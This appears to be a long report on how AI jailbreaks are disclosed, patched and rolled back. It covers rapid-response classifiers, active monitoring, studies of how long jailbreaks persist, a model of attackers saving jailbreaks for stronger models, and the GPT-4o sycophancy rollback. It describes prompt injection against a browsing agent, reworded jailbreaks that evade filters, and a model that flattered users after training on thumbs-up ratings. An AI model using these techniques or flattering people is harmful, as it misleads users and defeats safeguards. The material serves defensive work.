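Some researchers want an independent organisation to handle reports for the whole industry. Longpre and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They recommended a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them, which would make reports easier to reproduce and sort. They also asked developers to open disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and protect researchers from legal action. Because many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, they called for a shared system to pass reports on to everyone affected.

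Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give this task to a clearing house that takes reports all year. Its staff would check each researcher's identity, grade each jailbreak against a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The researcher would receive public credit and a reward funded jointly by the developers.

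Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. Because the centre deals with many companies, no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

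A clearing house would be most useful for jailbreaks that work on several models. Now, the researcher has to find the right contact at each company, and may have signed an NDA with one of them. With a clearing house, the researcher could file a single report and every company could start its repair on the same day. Developers can already exchange such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but outsiders can't see how much they use it for this.

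The clearing house would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. It could reduce this danger by deleting the full prompts once developers had received them, but checking whether a fix had worked would then be harder. Because developers would pay for the rewards, they might also press for lenient grades.

A clearing house also could not force a company to repair anything. If Barton-Cooper had been able to send the xAI report through one, xAI could still have ignored the report. But the clearing house would have known that xAI had not replied, could have warned the government, and would have set a date after which Barton-Cooper could describe the problem in public.

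## How a reported jailbreak is blocked

Once a developer has confirmed that a jailbreak works, it must decide what to change. The quickest repairs change the text or settings around the model, and the slowest change the model itself. Slower repairs usually stop more variations of an attack, so a developer may start with a quick one to limit the damage while it prepares a more thorough one.

### The available repairs

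Developers can change the instructions that a model receives with every request, for example by adding a warning about a new trick. This doesn't require retraining the model, but it works only if the model gives the warning more weight than the attacker's text.

A pattern filter blocks any request that contains particular wording. It reliably stops exact copies of a published jailbreak, which is useful when thousands of people paste the same text. It doesn't stop someone who rewords the prompt, and an overly broad pattern also blocks harmless requests.

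Moving the threshold of an existing classifier is quick too. Suppose the classifier blocks requests that score above 0.5, and prompts using a new jailbreak score about 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 blocks those prompts, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.35 and 0.5. Anthropic likewise accepts blocking some harmless requests when it widens its safety margin. Lowering the threshold doesn't stop a jailbreak whose prompts score close to zero.

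Retraining the classifier takes longer, because the developer needs new examples and has to test the result, but the retrained classifier can block rewordings that no fixed pattern would match. Anthropic says the classifier it retrained for Fable 5 in June 2026 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

The slowest of these repairs is to retrain the model. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining is expensive, so a released model's refusal training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Developers still do it, particularly for agents that browse the web. These agents face prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read.

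OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such repair. The company trained an AI attacker to look for prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. In one case, a malicious email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against the attacks it had found and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. OpenAI doesn't say how long the repair took, and it doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

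A quick but weak repair can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose a jailbreak causes 1,000 failures a day and a retrained classifier will take seven days. With no other repair, 7,000 failures will occur before the classifier is ready. If a pattern filter goes live after one day and stops 60% of the failures, the total falls to 3,400 (1,000 on the first day, then 400 a day for six days).

### One example, a thousand variants

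A developer often has only one or two examples of a new jailbreak, too few to train a classifier. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a solution in *Rapid Response*. Attackers had publicly broken new defences within hours of release, so the researchers studied how much a developer could block after a jailbreak had worked once.

Their method uses a language model to generate variants of the reported jailbreak. The model summarises how the jailbreak works, then writes a new one in the same style for a different harmful request. The researchers repeated this about 1,000 times for each type of jailbreak and trained a classifier on the results, together with harmless requests. Because the harmful request changes each time while the technique stays the same, the classifier learns to recognise the technique.

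The experiment had four main parts:

- Six families of published jailbreaks, including automatically rewritten requests, encoded text and conversations that escalate gradually.
- An altered version of each family, which the repairs never saw, to imitate attackers who adapt.
- Three models (GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B), each behind a classifier that checked requests.
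- Harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, to measure false positives.

The researchers compared five repairs: a retrained classifier, a pattern filter written by a language model, extra instructions added to each prompt, a simpler classifier that worked from a numerical summary of the prompt, and the unchanged existing classifier, which was shown the five most similar known attacks alongside each new request.

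The retrained classifier did best. After training on one example from each family, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same kinds of attack and more than 15-fold on the altered versions. The pattern filter also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same kinds of attack, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered versions. Added instructions sometimes worked better on the altered versions than on the originals, perhaps because a general warning depends less on exact wording.

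The 240-fold figure is less precise than it looks. The test used 100 harmful requests for each combination of attack and model. Even if every attack had succeeded at first, a 240-fold reduction would leave only about seven successes in the whole test, so two or three more would change the figure considerably.

All five repairs caused some extra refusals of harmless requests, and the retrained classifier caused the fewest. Peng and colleagues had adjusted its threshold to keep refusals at their original level. They had also trained it on harmless WildChat conversations, which probably helped it on a test drawn from the same collection.

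Generating more variants made attacks much less likely to succeed. When the researchers trained the classifier on the observed examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across the original and altered versions. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants per family, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less, and not consistently.

Added instructions worked better than both the classifier and the pattern filter when no variants of the reported jailbreak were available. They hardly improved with more variants, however, and the classifier did better once it had plenty. This supports using instructions in the first hours after a report and replacing them when the classifier is ready.

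### What the experiment assumes

Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer, but only after sending it. In their experiment, they used another AI model to judge which attacks had worked and treated its judgments as correct. A real developer may take weeks to discover a jailbreak.

The altered attacks were also fixed in advance. Nobody in the experiment studied the new classifier and searched for a way past it, as a determined attacker would. The researchers accept that attackers who know how the system adapts might design jailbreaks to exploit it. The 15-fold cut is therefore a better guide to real use than the 240-fold one, though it may still be optimistic. The researchers think rapid response suits failures that each do limited harm.

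### How jailbreaks change over time

New jailbreaks also appear gradually, as people modify old ones and share the results. To measure how this affects a classifier, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, an example of what researchers call drift.

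The obvious remedy is to retrain the classifier every week, but people would have to label each new prompt as harmful or harmless. The researchers tried letting the classifier do this itself:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the developer trains a classifier on them.
2. The classifier labels the next week's prompts.
3. The developer adds those prompts to the training data, treats the labels as correct, and trains a new classifier.
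4. The new classifier labels the following week, and so on.

With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the classifier missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period if it was never retrained. Retraining it weekly on its own labels reduced this to 0.3%, the same as retraining it weekly on human labels. The classifier could keep up with new jailbreaks because each week's looked much like the previous week's.

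The data may exaggerate how gradual the change was. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated. The researchers drew ten prompts a day from a set of 76 taken from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. Half the draws favoured prompts with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. Each prompt therefore appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful request each time, and a classifier that has learned it once will easily recognise it again. The data also leaves out narrow jailbreaks and those that unfold over several messages, and the researchers assume that attackers don't know about the classifier or try to evade it.

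Self-labelling also requires enough human labels at the start and a capable enough classifier. When people labelled only the first week of data, the self-trained classifier detected 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% detected by a classifier that was never retrained. Classifiers that were smaller or used less compute improved little or got worse when trained on their own labels, although they did very well when trained on human ones.

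### Jailbreaks unlike any seen before

Retraining a classifier on its own labels can make it worse at detecting a completely new jailbreak. Suppose the classifier recognises 95% of prompts that use a slightly altered technique. Those prompts enter the training data with the correct label, and the next version learns from them. But if it recognises only 10% of prompts that use a new technique, the other 90% enter the data labelled as harmless, and retraining reinforces the mistake.

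The 10% figure is realistic. When Piet and colleagues tested their self-trained classifier on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from the 2023 data, it caught 9% of one and 12% of the other.

To find such attacks, they built a second system, which they call active monitoring. It ignores how a prompt is worded and tests what the prompt does:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answers, and only exchanges with a harmful answer go further.
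2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request it carries.
3. The system attaches the suspected jailbreak to ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a test model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it flags the prompt as a jailbreak.

The third step distinguishes a universal jailbreak from a single bad request that the model answered. On the two new kinds of attack, active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-trained classifier. On the 2023 data, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

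Active monitoring helps detect a jailbreak sooner, but it doesn't prevent the first harmful answer because it starts only after that answer is given. It also tends to miss narrow jailbreaks, which fail when the system attaches them to other requests. On a service with a billion harmless exchanges a day, a 1% false positive rate would produce ten million false alarms. The researchers suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new threats for human analysts, who could then add confirmed examples to the classifier's training data. On a very large service, software would first have to group similar alerts so that people could review them.

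### Sixteen hours at Sangfor

The Chinese company Sangfor groups alerts this way in a production system. It sells a small classifier that screens requests and answers for banks and other businesses that use AI models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has retrained the classifier since April 2026.

Sangfor looks for both new jailbreaks and new harmful topics. Staff learn of new jailbreaks from customers, red-team exercises, research papers and online forums. To find new topics, software picks out conversations that differ greatly in meaning from anything in the training data and groups similar ones. Staff see a group once it contains 30 conversations. A failure that happens ten times a day would take at least three days to form a group that large.

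After staff confirm a threat, AI models do most of the remaining work:

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare at least 30 examples | 2 hours |
| AI models write about 4,000 training examples | 5 hours |
| The system checks the examples and selects the most useful | 3 hours |
| The system retrains the classifier | 6 hours |
| Extra training, if the first result isn't good enough | 8 hours |

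A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did it by hand. Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The AI models couldn't write that language well enough to produce good examples, so Sangfor's staff took over after two failed attempts.

The system grades each new classifier with an F1 score, which counts both kinds of mistake:

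F1 = 100 × 2H ÷ (2H + M + F)

H is the number of harmful exchanges the classifier catches, M is the number it misses, and F is the number of harmless exchanges it blocks. A classifier is ready for release if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and its score has not dropped more than five points on any earlier threat. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. A classifier in between gets the extra training.

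The old classifier's mistakes varied with the threat. It caught only 43% of harmful requests for help with gambling. It caught 97% of harmful requests framed as role-play, but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the repair, it caught almost the same share of harmful role-play requests and blocked only 1.7% of harmless ones. Developers who check only whether a patch stops the attack would miss this overblocking, and could easily cause it by training on harmful examples alone. Sangfor makes about half of its generated examples harmless so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything written in an unusual style.

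Ming and colleagues, several of whom work for Sangfor, chose six of the 15 threats for detailed testing, so a new customer might see weaker results. But they also tested the classifier on three sets of jailbreaks reproduced from other researchers' work, and the final version scored between 92 and 97. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks that develop over a long conversation. Staff still have to confirm every threat, partly because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples.

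### Hours to train, days to release

Sangfor's 16-hour figure covers the time until the classifier is trained, but not the review before release. Ming and colleagues say this review is one of the things that now limit how quickly the company can respond.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, but deploying it could add days. Shortening deployment by one day would therefore save far more time than training the classifier twice as fast, which would save at most 20 minutes.

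Anthropic had tested the variant-writing method of Peng and colleagues on about 16,000 prompts from red teaming of its first classifiers. It generated variants of the earlier half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than the original study because the later prompts came from people who had had time to adapt. But they had adapted to the old classifier and had no chance to try to beat the new one. False positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of difficult biology questions. Anthropic thought it could probably reduce them by generating more harmless biology examples.

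Some checks before a release can be very quick. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new classifier has raised the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.06%. The developer can run it alongside the old one, without letting it block anything, and count what it would have blocked. In 450,000 exchanges, the old rate would give 225 blocks and the new one 270. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 15, so a difference of 45 would stand out. A service with a billion exchanges a day handles 450,000 in about 40 seconds.

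Human testing takes much longer. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red teaming alongside automated tests, because a classifier developed with automated tests alone may do well on them and poorly elsewhere. The four participants or teams who passed Anthropic's 2025 public challenge each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Waiting for testers to spend that long on every patch would add most of a working week to the exposure window. Since the old classifier has a known hole, it will often make sense to release the new one after the automated checks and have people attack it once it is live.

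The developer also has to retest the surrounding software. This takes longer when the model is available through several apps and cloud services, because each may connect the classifier differently.

Confirming the report can also delay a repair, especially if the report arrives at night or over a weekend. In June 2026, Anthropic said it was setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to attack a power grid, it plans to start putting preliminary measures in place as soon as it confirms their severity.

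Anthropic gave a range of one to ten days for many repairs that only adjust its classifiers, and weeks to months for attacks that require a new kind of defence. It also forecast that its weapons safeguards would be open to a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone could find online on at most one day in every five to ten. For the forecast to hold, if each jailbreak works for three days, a new one can appear no more than once every 15 to 30 days. If each works for ten days, the limit is one every 50 to 100 days. The forecast therefore depends on how rarely people find these jailbreaks as well as on how quickly Anthropic can block them.

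## How long known jailbreaks keep working

Anthropic's forecast treats a jailbreak as something that works until a fix arrives and then stops. Many jailbreaks fade more gradually, and when people describe one as persistent they may mean any of three things:

- Circulation: people can still find the prompt online, whether or not it works.
- Exact reuse: the same prompt still obtains harmful answers.
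- Reworked reuse: a reworded version succeeds, or a new combination of the same techniques does, even if the original prompt fails.

A patch can stop exact copies of a jailbreak from working within a day. It doesn't stop people from sharing the jailbreak, and how well it blocks modified versions depends on how many variations it covers.

### The "Do Anything Now" prompts of 2023

The often-repeated figure of 240 days for how long jailbreaks persist dates from ChatGPT's first year. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Users of those platforms had identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

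The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of similar texts and took five prompts from each of the 11 largest. They tested each of these 55 prompts with 390 forbidden questions, asking each question five times per prompt. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average jailbreak got an answer 68.5% of the time and the best one 99.8%. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for over 240 days.

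The 240 days measure how long the prompt circulated. The success rates were measured on fixed model versions from March 2023, so they don't show whether the prompt still worked on the version ChatGPT was using 240 days later.

The 68.5% also overstates what the jailbreaks added, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without one. Many of the questions were requests for material such as legal opinions or political campaign content, which the model often provided anyway. The jailbreaks made much more difference for questions about illegal activity, raising the share answered from 5.3% to 51.7%.

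Most jailbreaks circulated for far less than 240 days. About 79% of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, and small families of jailbreaks lasted 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for large ones. Shen and colleagues think people keep sharing the prompts that work. If so, long circulation is some evidence of exact reuse, but it is weak because people also copy old prompts without testing them.

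To measure exact reuse directly, the researchers ran the same 55 prompts on two later versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answers without a jailbreak | Answers with the average jailbreak | Answers with the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

By November, the model was less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak added than one asked directly. It refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the blocked jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an unannounced safeguard. The refusal to do simple sums suggests that this safeguard detected the jailbreak's text and blocked the request regardless of the question.

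Small changes to a jailbreak's wording often got it past the blocking. They raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and the researchers typically needed fewer than ten attempts to improve on a blocked prompt. Within about eight months, exact copies had mostly stopped working, but reworded versions still worked. Some obscure jailbreaks also still worked unchanged; in a sample of 129 from the smaller families, three succeeded more than 80% of the time in November.

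### Old attacks on newer models

Most later retests show that published attacks lose effectiveness. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 11 published methods and tested them with 60 harmful questions on 12 models from the GPT and Llama families. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a single family.

Several of the methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported, partly because earlier graders often counted any willing reply as a success, even if it didn't answer the harmful question. Huang and colleagues required a complete answer. Comparing an old paper's success rate with a new one can therefore make a jailbreak seem to have lost more of its effectiveness than it has. The comparison between models avoids this problem because the same grader scored every model.

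One group of researchers also tracked its own attack after reporting it. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) records that by 5 June 2026 a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash was giving shorter, less detailed harmful answers to the attack. Four days later Anthropic released Fable 5 without an option the attack depended on. An Anthropic researcher had passed the group's report to the teams responsible, but the group doesn't know whether it influenced the decision.

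Newer models aren't always harder to break. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three Claude models on matched attacks. Fable 5 resisted them much better than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 lost most of that improvement. The kinds of requests the models were weak against also changed between versions, so tests of one version don't reliably predict how the next will perform.

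*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covered eight releases from four model families and found that attack success rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, but fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. The GPT increase came from prompts that included images, since success with text-only prompts fell slightly. Claude models still gave the least harmful answers overall.

Google's open-weight Gemma models also became easier to jailbreak before they became harder. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), an automated attacker succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. These rates are rough because each model had only three runs, but the attacker succeeded more often in every run on Gemma 3 than in any run on the other two. The attacker searched for its own prompts, so the study measures how easily someone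 can find a jailbreak, not whether an old one still works. It still gives developers a reason to rerun old jailbreaks on every new model, including those that an earlier version resisted.

### Published techniques in new combinations

A known jailbreak keeps working longer if attackers rework it than if they reuse it exactly. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) makes the general point that any particular jailbreak becomes less effective as companies update their models and filters, while the underlying weakness remains.

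In May 2025, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues reported in *Dark LLMs* that a method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading models. They then developed it into a broader attack that worked on nearly every model they tried. They give no success rates, so we can't tell how reliably the technique worked. When they contacted the companies, several didn't reply, and others said jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes.

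That December, *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested another published attack on ten models from eight companies, using 1,000 harmful requests. The attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on six of the models.

The most systematic evidence comes from FAR.AI, whose work lies behind the tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains, FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI then estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find one:

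| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every field tested, or $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

Some of the components came from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI notes that defences against all of these types of attack already exist and that other companies use them. Reworked jailbreaks therefore don't have to keep working, at least when they use techniques that are already public. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreaks in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either, which suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI had blocked these combinations before their latest releases.

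This is good evidence about old techniques but weaker evidence about new ones. AISI's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its launch, some within hours. FAR.AI also held some attacks back from its tests and estimates that a skilled attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models.

### A fix at one company leaves the others exposed

Jailbreaks often work on models other than the ones they were written for. Most of the 2023 prompts targeted ChatGPT, but the best of them succeeded at least 91% of the time on four models from other developers.

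*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a note by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), describes a more recent case, in which one jailbreak worked on eight companies' services with almost identical wording and another worked on seven. CERT/CC notified five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 6 March 2025. It notified Meta on 18 March and X, which it lists as the company behind Grok, on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days to respond and X 17 days.

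The note says that various companies had changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, but not which ones or when. Only DeepSeek has a statement on the page. It called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's design, and said it would keep improving its protection.

For a jailbreak that works on several models, the exposure window lasts until the slowest company has fixed it, because an attacker needs only one capable model that still answers. If eight companies each independently have an 80% chance of blocking a jailbreak within 30 days, the chance that all eight have done so by then is about 17% (0.8⁸). FAR.AI similarly argues that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest leading model. But an attacker who has to switch to a less capable model may get less useful help, so a fix at the company with the best model can still prevent a lot of harm.

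Public dates for a single company's repair are rare, but CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) includes some for one jailbreak. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and listed the jailbreak as mitigated when it published the note on 30 January 2025, so the repair took at most 45 days from notification, and possibly much less. When CERT/CC tested the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the prompt for breaking its rules and then answered it anyway, so OpenAI's system could already recognise the prompt as harmful but failed to block the answer.

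No major AI developer publishes how long it takes to fix jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that neither policymakers nor the public can see how quickly companies respond.

### When a patch helps attackers

In ordinary software, a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. An attacker compares the program before and after the patch, works out what changed, and attacks people who haven't updated. This used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch.

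AI has made it much faster to turn a published security patch into a working attack. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 18 security patches for the Firefox browser. The model produced working attacks for eight of the patched flaws, the first in just under an hour. Firefox fixes reached users a median of 19 days after they were published in the source code. On 21 patches for Windows, the model produced eight complete attacks at an average cost of about $2,000. The Firefox tests used only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, so an attack on a real user would take more work.

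A patch to a hosted AI model helps attackers less than a software patch does. It reaches every user at once, and outsiders can't compare the old classifier with the new one line by line. They can only send prompts and see which ones the system blocks. But a public description of a jailbreak that one company has fixed can guide attackers to companies that haven't fixed it. This is the closest parallel to software, where attackers can study a patch and target users who haven't installed it.

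Attackers don't need to study the fix to an open-weight model, because they can keep using the older version. For example, anyone can still use Gemma 3, which is more vulnerable than Gemma 4.

### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

The retests cover only jailbreaks that somebody has revealed. A July 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, argues that attackers may do better to keep a strong jailbreak secret until a more capable model comes out. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block, but waiting risks losing it anyway. The essay expresses this trade-off as

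**U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)**

U is the expected value of using the jailbreak after waiting Δ months, where using it today is worth 1. The half-life, h, is the number of months it takes for the chance that the jailbreak still works to fall by half. The capability doubling time, τ, is the number of months it takes for capability to double, and the essay assumes that each doubling adds one unit of value.

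Waiting a little longer raises the value of a working jailbreak at a relative rate of 1/(τ + Δ) per month and lowers its chance of survival at a rate of ln 2/h, where ln 2 is about 0.693. The attacker should wait until the two rates are equal, which gives

**best delay = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ)**

For τ, the essay uses 4.3 months, the recent doubling time of METR's "time horizon", which measures how long a task AI models can complete by how long it takes a person. Waiting then pays once the half-life exceeds about three months (4.3 × 0.693):

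| Half-life (months) | Best delay (months) | Chance that the jailbreak still works | Expected value (using it today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 | 13.0 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 | 30.3 | 42% | 3.4 |

The half-life matters most here, and nobody has measured it for secret jailbreaks. The 2023 prompts allow a very rough estimate for public ones. Their average success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 68.5% to 10.3% in 250 days, which corresponds to a half-life of about three months, right at the point where waiting becomes worthwhile. But from March to June, the rate fell so little that the same calculation gives a half-life of more than nine years. Jailbreaks seem to fail in steps, when the developer changes something, so a half-life, which assumes a steady rate of decline, describes them poorly.

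Secret jailbreaks probably last longer than public ones, because developers can't train on prompts they have never seen. For an attacker who can rework a failed prompt, the half-life of the technique also matters, and it is longer than the half-life of the exact wording. The essay cites an estimate by Ablon and Bogart that secret software flaws survive for a median of about five years. A jailbreak with that half-life would have a best delay of almost seven years, but probably no jailbreak would survive that many changes of model.

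The doubling time is also uncertain. In an update to its method, METR (2026) estimates it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. If τ is seven months, waiting helps only when the half-life exceeds 4.9 months, and the best delay for a half-life of 12 months falls from 13 months to about 10.

The assumption about value matters more. If the value doubled each time capability doubled, the attacker would do best to use the jailbreak immediately when its half-life (h) is shorter than the capability doubling time (τ), and to wait forever when it is longer. If the value stopped growing after one doubling, because the model could already do everything the attacker needed, the best delay for a half-life of 12 months would be only 4.3 months.

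The model also limits the attacker to one use of the jailbreak. Someone who could use it for months without the developer noticing would have no reason to wait. This is especially likely when companies ignore reports or leave well-known jailbreaks unfixed, so saving a jailbreak makes most sense against developers that look for new attacks and block them.

Some attackers need money now, and others may lose interest or get caught. If an attacker facing a 12-month half-life also has a 50% chance of dropping out within a year, the effective half-life is six months and the best delay falls to 4.4 months.

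The essay says it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence. Shen and colleagues found that one family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and that users had asked each other not to post them publicly. But those users were already using the jailbreaks, not saving them for a later model.

Repairing reported jailbreaks faster does little about one that an attacker is saving for later, because nobody has reported it. Its half-life depends on general improvements to the safeguards and on whether somebody else finds the same technique first. Bug bounties and automated searches make that more likely. In the essay's model, cutting the half-life from 12 months to three would lower the jailbreak's expected value from 1.9 to 1 and remove the reason to wait. The attacker might then use it immediately, but on a less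 capable AI model.

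## Rolling back or withdrawing a model

Preparing a patch takes hours or days, and some failures are too widespread or dangerous to allow in the meantime. The developer can instead return to an earlier version of the model or take it offline. Either step can stop a failure before anyone understands what caused it, but users lose whatever the newer model did well.

### What a rollback needs

A developer can roll back a model only if it has kept the earlier version, along with the instructions and classifiers that worked with it, and has enough computers to run it. The earlier version also has to be safer than the one it replaces. An older model may still be open to a jailbreak that the newer one resists, so a rollback that fixes one failure can bring back another.

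The developer also needs a trigger for rolling back or withdrawing the model, such as a set rate of harmful answers, and someone available at any hour with the authority to do it. Without an agreed trigger, staff have to argue about how bad the problem is while the model keeps running.

Suppose leaving the model running does h units of harm a day, losing it costs users c units a day, and switching costs s units once. If a patch will take D days and a rollback stops the failure completely, rolling back does less damage than waiting when

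**h·D > c·D + s**

If h is larger than c, the developer should roll back whenever the patch will take longer than s/(h − c) days. With h = 10, c = 4 and s = 12, the limit is two days. Nobody can put exact numbers on these quantities, but if the older version is almost as good as the new one, c is small and a shorter wait for the patch is enough to justify a rollback.

Switching models can take a lot of work for businesses that have built one into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the Fable 5 withdrawal, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to find every internal tool and automated agent that used the model, then disable or reroute it. Before moving to a substitute, they also had to consider whether it met their promises to customers, their data rules and their testing requirements.

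Recent cases differ greatly in how long each step took. The times in the table run from the moment the failure went live.

| Case | Noticed | First step to limit it | Reversal or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | About 3 days | Under 4 days (new instructions) | About 5 days (rollback) |
| Grok's extremist posts, July 2025 | Under 13 hours | 16 hours (public replies off) | About 4 days (return with repaired code) |
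| Grok's sexualised images, December 2025 | Publicly visible from the start | 10 or 11 days (paying users only) | Still incomplete after 5 weeks |
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026 | 2 days at most | 3 days (withdrawal) | 22 days (return with a new classifier) |

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

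User ratings used in training contributed to the failure. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

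Ratings also made the update look good before release. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. This was weak evidence that the update was safe, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks will probably earn them in a test too.

OpenAI's automated tests gave good results too, but none of the tests it ran before deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

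OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, according to a post by chief executive Sam Altman in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

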